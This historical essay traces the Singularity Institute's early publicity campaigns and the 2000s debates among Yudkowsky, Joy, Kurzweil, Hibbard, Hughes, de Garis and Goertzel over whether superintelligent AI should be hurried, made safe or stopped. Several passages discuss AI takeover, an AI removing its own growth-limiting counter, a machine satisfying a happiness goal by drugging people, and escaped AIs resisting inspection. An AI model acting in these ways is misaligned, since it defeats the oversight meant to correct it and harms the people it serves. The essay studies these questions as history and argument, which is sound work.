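The plan's first big test came when Yudkowsky had a paper to publicise. In September 2000 he had set out to write a small paper on how to design an AI that would stay benevolent. Eight months later it was 740 kilobytes, or roughly 100,000 words, more than twice as long as the rest of the work it was meant to join. On 18 April 2001, in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, Yudkowsky (2001) offered it for comment to "the academic and futurist communities". He said this was not the official launch and politely asked people to check the FAQ before commenting.

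Declan McCullagh covered the draft for *Wired* the next day, nearly two months before Yudkowsky issued the finished version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). McCullagh's article served as the first-step document in Yudkowsky's own scheme, where the paper itself belonged to the third step.

In *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines*, Leitl (2001) forwarded Yudkowsky's reply to the Extropians. Yudkowsky liked the headline, "Making HAL your Pal", and thought the summary was great, but he began to worry at the first sentence, which was about him and his "young life". He felt there was too much about who had produced the work and whether he was a nice person, and nothing specific enough to make a cognitive scientist curious. He would rather "turn grey and faceless" than let his life story get in the way.

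After the article came out, he thought one line would have helped, saying that nobody imposes friendliness on the AI because friendliness is what it wants. He blamed part of the trouble on inexperience and prepared a better line for next time, that any damn fool can design a system that works "if nothing goes wrong".

His own strategy may also have contributed. He had told writers to stress the quest, and a story about a quest needs a main character. A self-taught young man who wants to save the world is an easier story to tell than the design of an AI's goals, so even a reporter who wasn't hostile could have chosen it.

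In the same reply, Yudkowsky said there was a good chance that the government would interfere and "mess up the Singularity". He let McCullagh send this to Politech, a mailing list on politics and technology, even though he hoped that politicians would not notice.

The reaction among the Extropians was more damaging, since they were the preselected audience. Leitl agreed with an anonymous comment: "Worthless speculation. Call me when you have running code." He added that nothing convinces people better than a killer demo. Adrian Tymes, a programmer on the list, agreed. He said that he had once offered to help build part of Yudkowsky's software and that Yudkowsky had asked him to wait for some notes. Yudkowsky answered that the Institute had "a total of one full-time guy", who had other priorities. Matthew Gingell, another member, told him to stop posting and accomplish something that could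 speak for itself.

Yudkowsky replied, fairly, that the Institute had never pretended to have any code and was begging for the money to write some. But the recruitment estimate didn't account for the staff needed to work with volunteers. Tymes was the kind of person the publicity was meant to attract, a programmer who had read about the project and volunteered. The Institute had nobody free to work with him, and reaching ten times as many readers would not have solved that problem.

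### "3 Laws Unsafe"

Three years later the Institute tried to reach a much larger audience. 20th Century Fox released *I, Robot*, a film named after Isaac Asimov's book of stories, on 16 July 2004. Asimov's robots obey three laws. They must not harm a human or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. They must obey human orders unless doing so breaks the first law. They must protect themselves unless doing so breaks either of the others.

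Yudkowsky had long worried about these laws. In the Plan he described a nightmare in which the Institute's own board lost its nerve at the last moment and demanded that he build them into the AI. Emerson now wanted to ask filmgoers whether the laws were a real solution. In his May bulletin he asked for designers, writers and people who could raise the site's search ranking for phrases related to the film.

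*Singularity Institute Announces "3 Laws Unsafe" Campaign* (Emerson, 2004) announced a website that launched the day before the film *I, Robot* opened. It promised articles by several authors, weekly polls, a blog, a newsletter and a reading list. Emerson called the film "a wonderful chance" to engage more people in the perils and promise of AI.

The press release was a mild first step. The word "singularity" appeared only in the Institute's name. Emerson did not mention Powers, immortality or human extinction, and he promised that greater intelligence would help with disease, poverty and hunger, much as the sixth commandment recommended. It is less clear that he met the tenth, because a reader who went from the press release to the May bulletin might well have felt oversold. In the release he contrasted Asimov's laws with the Institute's "detailed approach" to creating a humane mind, but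 in the bulletin he had told supporters that "a great deal of work" remained on the theory of friendliness and that the project could not responsibly begin without it.

The articles were more modest. *Tuulimyllyt päreiksi* (2004), a Finnish blog post from the day the film opened, quotes three of them. Sandberg wrote that the site was needed to remind people not to trust simplicity unconditionally. Anissimov argued that human goals still come from evolution even when people try to throw them out. The novelist Greg Bear asked whether the Ten Commandments were just a wordier version of the Three Laws.

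The campaign's target, Asimov's laws, was easy to criticize. Emerson acknowledged that Asimov had written many of his stories about ways the laws go wrong. In the film, a computer concludes from the laws that it should take over. The Extropians had already found more flaws in May. Lorrey suggested that a sufficiently advanced AI might decide it was no longer a robot but a god, and so exempt itself. Tymes (2004), in *"3 Laws Unsafe" by the Singularity Institute*, replied that the makers could write "this unit" instead of "a robot" in the law, but he agreed with the general point. It was easier to persuade people who had seen the film that the laws were unsafe than that the Institute had something better.

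News of the site travelled quickly, mostly in Emerson's words. Slashdot was the first publication on Yudkowsky's list of targets. It ran *I, Robot Hits the Theaters*, by tyleremerson and Carr, which placed Emerson's notice above a reader's review of the film. The blog Boing Boing printed much the same notice from Emerson, and the Foresight Institute carried *singularity institute on 3 laws*, also by Emerson. On Physics Forums, a member called Ontoplankton recommended the articles and asked what others thought. This was good publicity for a group with almost no money, but none of these outlets had done any reporting.

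The campaign's results are hard to judge. The Slashdot item drew 639 comments, but it was also a film review on opening day, so the comment count is a poor measure of interest in the Institute. If 10,000 Slashdot readers had read the site, Yudkowsky's rate for a preselected audience would have implied 100 recruits, more than five times the number of people Emerson had thanked in May, but it is unclear whether anything like that happened. Robotics researchers still remembered the site in 2009 as an attempt to counter public expectations of robots.

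### Who came

The best evidence for putting recruits first comes from Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, who was one himself. In an interview, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked him whether any of the Institute's papers or tools were likely to help make AI friendly (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Tallinn said he knew little of the Institute's research. He thought its most important contribution "by far" was pointing out the problem, and it had been the first group to bring the problem to his attention.

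Tallinn was the sort of technology millionaire Yudkowsky had hoped to reach, and a few people like him could do more for the Institute than thousands of filmgoers. His testimony shows that he heard the warning through the Institute, but not that magazine articles or the film campaign had reached him. Tallinn also quoted Moshe Looks, an AI developer at Google, who had told a conference that other developers should listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right".

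By 2011 the Singularity Institute was no longer avoiding the general public. According to its *Strategic Plan* (2011), the Institute's annual Singularity Summit attracted about 1,000 people and coverage from *Time* and *The New York Times*. Yudkowsky had hoped to finish a seed AI before the public noticed, but this attention came before anyone had built one.

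## Should the singularity be hurried, made safe or stopped?

While the Singularity Institute was learning to publicise its cause, Yudkowsky changed his mind about what the cause required. In 1999 he had wanted superhuman AI as soon as possible, mainly so that it would arrive before a war fought with nanotechnology. By 2003 he admitted he did not know how to make such a machine safe, and he had decided not to build one until he did. Other people who took the warning seriously wanted to stop the research or put it under public control, and some thought the Institute had exaggerated the danger.

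### Why Yudkowsky gave up speed

Besides the race against nanowar, Yudkowsky had a moral argument for speed. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, reconstructed it from memory and attributed it to himself in 1997:

1. Perhaps life has no meaning. In that case every outcome is worth the same, and it makes no difference what anyone does.
2. That possibility therefore drops out when people compare actions, so they can act as if life has a meaning even though they don't know what it is.
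3. Humans are still arguing about the meaning of life, so the problem is probably too hard for them. They should build a superintelligence to solve it.
4. Anyone who objects that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity must think either that this would be right or that nothing is right. If it would be right, nobody should object. If nothing is right, building the machine can't be wrong.

The second step works. If m is the chance that life has a meaning, and every outcome in a meaningless world is worth zero, then an action's expected value is m times its value in a meaningful world. Changing m doesn't change which action is best.

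The fourth step fails because it omits the possibility that killing everyone is wrong and the machine does it anyway. Yudkowsky had assumed, without noticing, that any mind that worked out what was right would feel bound to do it, and he gave up this premise. Without it, a more intelligent machine is not necessarily kinder, so someone has to design it to be kind.

He warned readers that he didn't trust his memory, and said it was too painful to reread what he had written. His old posts only partly support his account. In 1998 he did tell the Extropians that superintelligent beings would be better at working out what goodness is. But in October 1999 he was willing to put the chance of a benevolent AI as low as 10%, so he had doubts well before the change of mind he describes.

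By June 2001, when Yudkowsky finished *Creating Friendly AI*, he regarded benevolence as an engineering problem. He wanted a machine that would choose to stay friendly, because he thought people had already lost if they needed to restrain it. One of his safeguards was a "controlled ascent". If the AI made 50,000 improvements to itself while nobody was watching, the value it placed on further growth would fall from +1,000 to −100, and it would slow down and call the programmers. At 51,000, the value would fall to −10,000 and it would stop. The AI would have to accept this as a precaution against its own mistakes, since a machine that could rewrite itself could also remove the counter.

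He still wanted to hurry, and he had a new reason. Faster computers make it easier to build an AI, until any good hacker can do it or one arises by accident, but they don't make it easier to understand friendliness. So the longer people wait, the more likely someone is to build an AI without knowing how to make it safe.

He thought safety would not slow a project down much for the time being. He expected it to take at most a tenth as many programmer-hours as the rest of the AI. Once computers were powerful enough for crude methods such as simulated evolution, careful projects would lose ground to careless ones. He wrote that humanity might then survive ten leading projects in competition, "but not a hundred".

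This argument depends on what people do during the delay. Computing power won't produce a theory of friendliness, but twenty years of research might. Whether delay helps or harms depends on whether the theory catches up with the hardware or falls further behind. In 2001 Yudkowsky had only just written the first version of the theory and couldn't know how much was missing.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes looking back in late 2002 at his designs from 1997 and realising what they would have done. He compares his earlier self to a teenager who doesn't wear a seat belt, because he had accepted that an AI might go wrong but had never felt that it could really happen. He had also been comparing himself with rival projects, and he now saw that even the best project in the world could kill everyone. He decided he must not go ahead until he knew it was safe.

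Saying so lowered his status, since the field respected people who had code or were ready to write it. He also became more sympathetic to enhancing human brains, which he had once dismissed as too slow. In December 2002 he wrote that he would like to see research organisations try it, and he offered them his ideas if someone would put up at least $100 million a year.

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that anyone who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete AI design would miss important things. He also expected the first powerful AI to arrive before the solution, so he thought a group that insisted on solving friendliness first would probably lose the race. Another commenter replied that there is no point in arriving sooner unless you know the result will be good.

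That is a good answer for a group deciding whether to switch on its own machine. It doesn't help if a careless group is going to switch one on anyway, because Yudkowsky still had no way to stop anyone but himself.

### Joy's proposal

Bill Joy had proposed one in April 2000. He was a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer company, and had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, so it was hard to dismiss him as someone who feared computers. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired*, Joy (2000) traced his alarm to a conversation with Kurzweil in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998.

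Kurzweil gave Joy part of a forthcoming book. It quoted a passage about people drifting into such dependence on machines that turning them off would be suicide. Joy saw some merit in the passage, which troubled him because its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured one of Joy's friends.

Joy worried about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves, so a single accident could spread without limit. These technologies also required no rare materials or large factories, unlike nuclear weapons, so a small group with the right knowledge might be able to do enormous damage. He thought that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, and that an intelligent robot might be possible by then.

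He rejected both defences that the Lifeboat Foundation would later adopt, escape into space and protective shields. He asked who would take responsibility for the people left behind if others fled into space, and thought the dangers might follow those who left. He also thought an artificial immune system strong enough to stop runaway nanotechnology might itself attack living things.

The remaining option was what Bill Joy called relinquishment. He wanted people to stop developing the most dangerous technologies, which would mean giving up the search for certain kinds of knowledge. He never specified which AI research he would end, but he said more about enforcement. He wanted inspections like those for biological weapons but on a much larger scale, covering computer networks as well as laboratories. Companies would need new protection for their trade secrets before they would let inspectors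 in. Scientists would swear something like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it, even if they suffered for it.

Joy's best example was the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for anyone else. The United States had realised that they were hard to invent but easy to copy, so developing them would arm its enemies. The same reasoning applies well to software. But the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly ran a vast programme to make them. The example therefore gives a country a reason to stop its own work, but little assurance that others will do the same. Biological weapons also had almost no commercial value, while Joy knew that AI and genetics had a great deal.

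Kurzweil (2000) replied to Joy that October in *Promise and Peril*. He shared Joy's fears and said he often ended up defending him against people who thought the technologies were impossible. But he argued that a broad ban would drive the work underground, leave terrorists with a monopoly on the expertise, and deny treatments to people with cancer. He also argued that nobody could ban nanotechnology on its own, because miniaturisation was heading towards it in every industry.

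Kurzweil accepted what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. For example, engineers could agree never to build machines able to copy themselves in the wild, or could make each machine fetch its copying instructions from a secure central server. He also wanted regulators and computer-assisted surveillance. He concluded that he and Joy disagreed only about how much to give up. But both examples of relinquishment were about physical machines, and he named no kind of AI research to give up, although he had listed robots smarter than humans among the dangers.

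Yudkowsky was much less conciliatory. In *Creating Friendly AI* he objected to Joy's use of the word "we". If "we" were united enough to give up AI, he wrote, "we" could more easily end world hunger. The most he could imagine was a ban by the United States and most other countries, and even then computers would keep improving until a lone hacker could build an AI. He suggested that anyone who wanted to halt progress in computing should first try eliminating all nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses.

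He also thought that people liked relinquishment because they wanted to run from danger, even when a slight change of course would be safer. He compared two choices. One was a 95% chance of facing a 90% risk of extinction, with a 5% chance of escaping all risk. The other was the certainty of facing a 20% risk. The first choice carries an 85.5% chance of extinction, but he thought many people would prefer it because it offered some hope of complete safety.

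The example depends heavily on its invented numbers. Suppose a successful ban removes the risk, and going ahead without one carries a 20% risk. If a failed ban raises the risk to 90%, a ban is worth trying only if its chance of success is above 78%. If a failed ban raises the risk only to 25%, that threshold falls to 20%. The case for a ban therefore depends heavily on how much worse a failed ban would be than no ban. Yudkowsky thought it would be worse because outlaws would care less about safety and researchers could no longer discuss friendliness openly, but he did not estimate how much worse. Campaigners for a pause in the 2020s faced the same objection.

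### Hibbard's regulations

Joy relied partly on the consciences of scientists, but Hibbard didn't expect scientists to be in charge. In *Public Education and Control*, a chapter of his book *Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2002) warned that nobody could guarantee that intelligent machines would serve everyone's happiness. He argued that they would do so only if the public understood the issues and took control of the design.

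Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, argued that individual researchers might have the breakthrough ideas, but rich organisations would soon buy, copy or seize them. The dangerous AIs would run on computers costing $5 billion, not on the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks. Corporations would build AI for profit, and governments would build it for political and military power. Hibbard believed that only a strong public movement could force elected governments to make these organisations do otherwise.

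He was answering a section of *Creating Friendly AI* in which Yudkowsky had dismissed regulation. Yudkowsky expected Congress to choose whatever sounded most reassuring, probably some unbreakable version of Asimov's laws. He preferred to rely on the tendency of the brightest researchers to have the most advanced projects. He also doubted that inspectors could check for friendliness. He argued that a law can force programmers to write code that looks well organised but can't make them understand good organisation.

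Hibbard noticed that the Institute's guidelines relied on words such as "good", "valid" and "mistaken" without defining them. A company could therefore follow the guidelines and still give its machine any goals. In his reply on 10 May 2003, Yudkowsky conceded that the theory was incomplete and agreed that this was alarming, but he thought Hibbard had misunderstood the danger. Few people want to destroy the world, he wrote, and "the problem is people doing it by accident". He expected that anyone who tried to build a superintelligence to get rich would lose control of it and die along with everybody else.

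Yudkowsky suspected that he and Hibbard were imagining different machines. He thought Hibbard meant powerful tools that many organisations would acquire bit by bit, while he feared a single program that would improve itself extremely fast, which people on the mailing lists called a "hard takeoff". If AI did arrive gradually, he said, he might "write it off as ordinary politics". Hibbard replied the next day that he had never held several of the views Yudkowsky had listed. He pointed out that officials already regulated nuclear power stations, which nobody found simple. Goertzel, in a later passage that Hibbard quoted, also identified the speed of the takeoff as the most important disagreement.

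Yudkowsky then issued a challenge. He asked for one specific regulation, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the odds, and said that every previous advocate of regulation had failed to provide one. On 29 May Hibbard posted a draft, admitting that he had no practical experience of politics or law enforcement:

- Any machine that could learn, and that could perform more than about 10¹⁵ operations a second, would have to start with human happiness as its only goal. It would recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language, after training by experts in human behaviour.
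- In the strict version, only a government project could build such machines. In a milder version, private groups could get licences, but inspectors would sit in their design teams and the designers would have to prove that they were complying.
- Manufacturers would sell the most powerful chips only to inspected computing centres, or would build in a device that shut the chips down if someone joined too many of them together without a certificate.
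- Police would recruit informers to find illegal projects, and treaties would set up an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy.

The limit of 10¹⁵ operations a second was 25 times the speed of the Earth Simulator in Japan, then the fastest computer in the world. But by the early 2020s a single data centre chip could perform about that many simple operations a second, and ordinary game consoles had passed the limit Hibbard suggested for chips. Regulators would have had to keep revising the figures, and Hibbard said that any plan must adapt.

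Yudkowsky argued, as Hibbard quoted him the next day, that a machine could satisfy the goal by drugging everyone into bliss, or by replacing people with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The machine would seem to work perfectly until it was powerful enough to do this. Hibbard answered that an intelligent machine would learn that human happiness comes from things like family, freedom and good health. He wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. In 2006 Hibbard added that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than people do, so tiny pictures of smiling faces would not fool it.

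Yudkowsky had the better argument. Hibbard wouldn't replace his wife with a recording because he cares about her and not only about the sound. He assumed that a machine trained on the sound would come to care about her too, which was what he needed to prove. A more accurate recogniser would rule out the mannequins but might still accept people smiling because of a drug.

The objection is weaker against the rest of the draft. Inspectors, licences and limits on chips could all work with a different goal, or with a simple prohibition. Yudkowsky had even given a reason to limit computers when he wrote on 10 May that the largest ones were the most dangerous, because people with enough computing power might create an AI without understanding it. This also weakens the case for his earlier trust in the brightest researchers, who would not necessarily have the most money for hardware. But he could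 fairly reply that a regulator enforcing Hibbard's goal would have made every project adopt a fatal design, including those whose researchers knew better.

### Ordinary politics

James Hughes, a sociologist and bioethicist, set out a wider political programme, which he called democratic transhumanism, in his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg*. He wanted people to be free to enhance their bodies and minds, as the Extropians did, but unlike most of them he also wanted governments to make sure that the technology was safe and that everyone could afford it.

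In September 2007 Hughes presented his ideas about AI at the Singularity Institute's annual summit, joking that he might sound "a little bit like Darth Vader". In *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, Hughes (2007) compared a powerful AI first to a car and then to a nuclear bomb. He argued that people should need a licence to run an advanced AI, as they do to drive. He also suggested that perhaps only governments should own superintelligences above a certain level, just as only governments should own nuclear weapons. Some technology might need an outright ban, he said, and delaying the singularity might sometimes be better than being dead.

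Hughes also looked to existing institutions. Forty countries restricted exports of supercomputers and encryption software under the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, and he wanted futurists to talk to the people who ran such agreements. He also wanted computer-security teams to watch for AIs that had escaped or evolved by accident. In the week of his talk, a network of up to two million infected computers was attacking researchers who tried to examine it, suggesting that software far less intelligent than a person could resist inspection.

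He acknowledged that to catch dangerous AIs, the police might need an AI nearly as powerful, and that they might control it no better than a soldier controls an elephant on a battlefield. He hoped that enhancing human intelligence would keep people one step ahead. He accused Singularitarians of millennialist habits of thought, and expected them to answer that an AI would leave everyone behind in "3.5 seconds". If so, he said, people should be discussing how to prevent it. That is a reasonable answer, but if an AI could advance that fast, licences and detectors would be useless unless officials found the project before anyone ran it.

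Dale Carrico, a scholar of rhetoric at Berkeley and a former ally of Hughes, came to think the whole subject was a distraction. On his blog *Amor Mundi* in 2007, he criticised what he called "superlative" talk about technology. He argued that futurists inflated real research in computing, medicine and materials into superintelligence, endless life and unlimited wealth, which reminded him of the powers believers attribute to God. In his view, they neglected the political questions that real technologies already raised, such as who pays for them, who benefits and who bears the risks.

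Carrico was right that arguments about a solar system made of computers seldom mentioned anyone's wages or medical bills. But he needed to show that the attention these arguments received would otherwise have gone to better causes. The Singularity Institute's income was hardly large enough to deprive other political causes of funding. And if superintelligence might arrive within a few decades, planning for it was no more a distraction than planning for climate change. Carrico's critique therefore depends on his belief that the event was fantasy. Hughes, who thought it likely, had tried to connect it to people's livelihoods by discussing unemployment in his talk. He wanted countries to pay everyone an income out of what robots produced.

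### De Garis's war

Hughes and Hibbard hoped politics could settle the question. Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who had worked on building artificial brains in Japan and Belgium, expected the dispute to end in a war that would kill billions. In his 2005 book *The Artilect War*, he used the word "artilect", short for "artificial intellect", for a machine vastly more intelligent than any human. He predicted that this century's politics would divide people into "Cosmists", who would want to build artilects because they saw it as humanity's highest purpose, and "Terrans", who would want to stop them because the artilects might exterminate everyone.

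De Garis argued that neither side could risk compromise. To a Terran, even a small chance of extinction is intolerable, and once the machines exist it will be too late to fight. The Terrans must therefore attack first, and the Cosmists, knowing this, will prepare. To estimate the deaths, he extrapolated from the death tolls of major wars between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each of which had killed far more people than the last. With late-twenty-first-century weapons, he estimated that billions would die.

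A trend through so few wars proves little, and no war since 1945 has continued it. De Garis's argument also depends on AI developing slowly enough for the public to see the danger and form armies, but too quickly for them to reach an agreement. In a hard takeoff there would be no time for a war. He could reply that people have fought terrible wars over much less than the survival of the species. Hibbard took a version of the idea seriously. His draft regulation warned that frightened governments might start "a sort of 'national security war over AI'", and he gave this as a reason to seek the public's consent early.

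De Garis did not join the Terrans. He admitted that he was torn, but he kept working on artificial brains while warning that his work might lead to the war. Yudkowsky had done something similar in 1999, when he urged people to build an AI quickly even though he was not sure it would be benevolent.

### Goertzel's doubts

Goertzel had once admired the Institute. He praised *Creating Friendly AI* when it came out, and he later served as the Institute's director of research while running his own project to build a general AI. In October 2010 he published a blog post, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, arguing against the idea that anyone who built an advanced AI without something close to a proof of its safety would very probably cause human extinction.

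He complained that he could not find a careful written argument for this, so he pieced one together. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about people. Human values are complicated and fragile, so even a machine with roughly human values might drift away from them. A machine of human ability might also become far more powerful before anyone could correct it.

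Goertzel answered that people would design AIs, teach them and live alongside them, not pick a mind at random. He doubted that human values were as fragile as the Institute believed, because they had changed a great deal over the centuries without collapsing. He thought a hard takeoff was possible but expected researchers to have simpler, childlike AIs to study long before one happened. They could use what they learned to develop a proper theory of machine ethics, which he thought nobody could do in advance. Legg had made much the same point to Yudkowsky two years earlier.

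He also doubted that the proof was possible. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) argued that the proof would probably require dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics, and that someone would first have to define "friendliness" formally.

Yudkowsky's mannequins illustrate the obvious difficulty with this plan. A weak AI might behave well only because it can't yet do anything else, so studying childlike machines would teach researchers the wrong lesson. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he had also compared builders who said "I do not know it cannot work" to people who expect to win the lottery. Goertzel could fairly object that teaching a machine is not like buying a ticket, since the builders are aiming at something. In 2010 nobody had a general AI to examine, so neither man had the evidence to say how much that aim helps.

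Goertzel's two arguments also don't support each other. A proof of safety may well be impossible, but that doesn't make an unproven machine safe. If he was right about the proof and the Institute was right about the danger, the sensible conclusion was to stop development, as Joy had argued.

### Facts and authority

Goertzel and Yudkowsky both wanted an AI that treated people well, but they disagreed about how to get one and how much warning there would be if it went wrong. Experiments could in principle settle that dispute. Joy and Kurzweil also differed mostly about a matter of fact, whether a broad ban would work. The Cosmists and Terrans, by contrast, could agree on the exact probability of extinction and still go to war, because one side thinks that building a greater mind is worth the risk.

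Hibbard and Yudkowsky disagreed about both kinds of question, which is partly why they made so little progress. Yudkowsky might have accepted a large role for ordinary politics if everyone had known that AI would develop gradually, but Hibbard would have wanted the public to decide even if everyone had known that it would arrive suddenly. Hibbard later wrote in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005) that people had always been roughly equal in intelligence and that machines threatened to end that. He wanted a political movement to protect equality, and that aim would have remained necessary however fast AI developed.

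Yudkowsky thought the question of who should decide could be avoided. He told Hibbard that there was "nothing to fight over". He argued that someone who knew how to give an AI any values at all could give it values that fairly represented the human species, and then nobody would have a conflicting interest to vote on. He also thought the AI would have to be capable of moral progress, because he did not want to impose the morals of 2003 on the future. Women and black people had lacked the vote in America a century earlier, he wrote, and later generations would probably find his own time barbaric too.

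In 2004 he developed this into a proposal called collective volition, in which an AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) considered it an improvement on the guidelines but complained that it still discounted politics before the singularity. That complaint is hard to answer, because somebody has to choose the method and decide that the program is ready before the AI can work out what humanity would want. A person could think the method fair and still not trust the Singularity Institute or a government to carry it out.

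Voting also has limits. Yudkowsky told Hibbard that Congress could not understand "how little it knows", and a majority can't make a defective design safe. But the public could decide whether to take a risk even if it could not design the machine. Suppose everyone had accepted that a superintelligence carried a 20% chance of extinction, the lower figure in Yudkowsky's 2001 example. By his reasoning that year, it should be built if every alternative was more dangerous. Hibbard held that people who cared enough about humanity to want to keep it safe should also ask for humanity's consent.

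## How did journalists, scientists and scholars respond?

Hibbard wanted the public to decide whether anyone should build superhuman machines. People outside the mailing lists probably knew the subject mostly from magazines and Kurzweil's books, where the usual story was about living forever.

The *Observer* set a comic tone early with its 1995 cover story, which McClellan wrote for the general readers of a British Sunday newspaper. The strapline called the Extropians "a boundlessly optimistic Californian cult". One member tried to show McClellan a handshake that ended with a leap to the stars, but the ceiling was too low. The group's plan for a television news programme devoted entirely to scientific advances reminded him of Soviet reports on tractor production. He put the group at about 360 paid-up members, with another 500 people following the email list, and More admitted that the Extropy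 Institute was just scraping by.

McClellan was fairer than his jokes suggest. He found More so calm and reasonable that he felt drawn in, and he pointed out that scientists in respectable American laboratories discussed the same ideas. But he conveyed the Extropians' optimism without mentioning the singularity or any danger from machines, although Vinge had presented his warning in a paper two years earlier.

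### Kurzweil's book

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* became a bestseller in 2005. Lev Grossman later summarised its argument in a cover story for Time (2011):

1. Kurzweil plotted how much computing power $1,000 would buy. It had doubled every couple of years, and the curve stayed smooth when he took it back to 1900, through machines built from vacuum tubes and relays.
2. He found similar curves for the price of memory, the cost of sequencing DNA and the number of computers on the internet.
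3. He extended the curves. Scientists would reverse-engineer the brain by the mid-2020s, and computers would reach human intelligence by the end of that decade. In 2045, the year of his singularity, people would create about a billion times as much artificial intelligence as all the human intelligence that existed when he made the forecast.

Reviews were often favorable. *Publishers Weekly* found the vision "downright plausible", according to a selection of reviews released to promote Kurzweil's book. Publishers do not reprint bad reviews, so the selection doesn't show how many critics disliked it. *Living forever* (2005), a commentary from the news agency UPI, included the writer George Gilder's claim that Kurzweil's ideas made other roads to the computer future "look like goat paths to Patagonia".

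Kurzweil thought the singularity carried real risks, but he was cheerful about it, and people assumed other Singularitarians were too. In April 2006, a commenter on the life-extension blog post *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th* (2006) complained that Singularitarians were too confident of a good outcome. Anissimov was astonished and replied, "Everyone is horribly afraid that the Singularity will be a disaster", adding that they spent much of their time arguing that it was more likely to go wrong than right. The commenter deferred to him but said that what he had read still gave him the opposite impression.

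The science journalist John Horgan also mistook Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he recalled that his 2008 interview with Yudkowsky went badly because of this assumption. Yudkowsky in fact disagreed with Kurzweil about the timing, humans merging with machines, and whether things would turn out well by default.

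### The Singularity Summits

The Singularity Institute was partly to blame for the confusion. With Kurzweil and Thiel it founded the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that ran from 2006, and Kurzweil spoke at every one until the Institute sold the event. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* lists the talks, from which these speakers come:

| Year and place | Ticket | Attendance | Among the speakers |
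|---|---|---|---|
| 2006, Stanford | free | at most about 1,800 | Bostrom, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, the environmental writer Bill McKibben |
| 2007, San Francisco | $50 | about 600 | Hughes, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, Peter Norvig of Google |
| 2008, San Jose | | 500 | Vinge, Horgan, Intel's technology chief Justin Rattner |
| 2009, New York | $498 | more than 800 | Hanson, Wolfram, the philosopher David Chalmers |
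| 2010, San Francisco | | probably 800 to 1,000 | Legg, Demis Hassabis, the magician and debunker James Randi |
| 2011, New York | | probably 800 to 1,000 | Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark, the economist Tyler Cowen |
| 2012, San Francisco | | several hundred | Vinge, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Steven Pinker |

The attendance figures are rough. *Singularity Summit at Stanford*, an events listing by michaelroyames (2006), gave the hall about 1,800 seats, so the figure of "more than two thousand" in a much later newsletter, *The Year Was 2006*, is probably too high. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, counted about 600 people at the second Summit. But *Singularity Summit 2008* (2008), a notice for the third, put the 2007 ticket income at $50,000, or 1,000 tickets at $50 each. Either Bailey's count was low or some people paid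 more. The Daily Grail's *Singularity Summit 2008* reported that the third Summit sold out. The range for 2010 and 2011 combines MIRI's statement that the event regularly drew over 800 people with the Institute's own figure of about 1,000.

The ticket price changed more than the size of the audience. The Institute and its sponsors paid the $110,000 cost of the first Summit. Emerson (2007), in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, said that he had kept the ticket at $50 to bring in a large audience and raise awareness. Two years later, a ticket cost almost ten times as much. If all 800 people in New York had paid full price, ticket sales would have raised nearly $400,000, though speakers and guests presumably came free.

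The organisers invited critics to speak from the start, which sects do not usually do. *short attention span theater* (2006), by Steve Jurvetson, an investor who was there, describes Hofstadter using his own cartoons to rebut Kurzweil's prediction about uploading. In 2008 Kurzweil debated Horgan and Glenn Zorpette, an editor who had just published a mocking special issue on the singularity. In 2010 the biologist Dennis Bray argued that electronic circuits are a poor comparison for a living cell because a cell can take on so many chemical states.

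To clear up the confusion, Yudkowsky gave a talk at the 2007 Summit separating three ideas that were all called the Singularity: Kurzweil's steadily accelerating change, Vinge's horizon beyond which nobody can predict the future, and Good's intelligence explosion. These ideas are hard to reconcile. If Kurzweil can predict events in 2045 by extending a curve, the future is not unpredictable in Vinge's sense. And if an AI starts improving itself, there is no reason for progress to stay on the curve.

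Several talks on the 2007 programme had titles about the behaviour and safety of advanced AI. Only one of the 21 items listed for 2010 has a title about making AI friendly, and the others include talks on energy, a mouse that regenerates and the minds of parrots. Titles are a crude measure of content, but a reporter who spent two days in the audience in 2010 could easily have concluded that AI risk was one interest among many.

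Reporters mostly treated the subject playfully. Bailey, writing for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, asked whether a superhuman AI would keep people as pets or turn the Earth, people included, into "computronium", matter organised for computing. The Associated Press story, which a blogger reposted in *i think i saw this movie* (2007), was more serious. It opened by explaining black holes, then reported the researchers' warning that the time to work on ethics was now.

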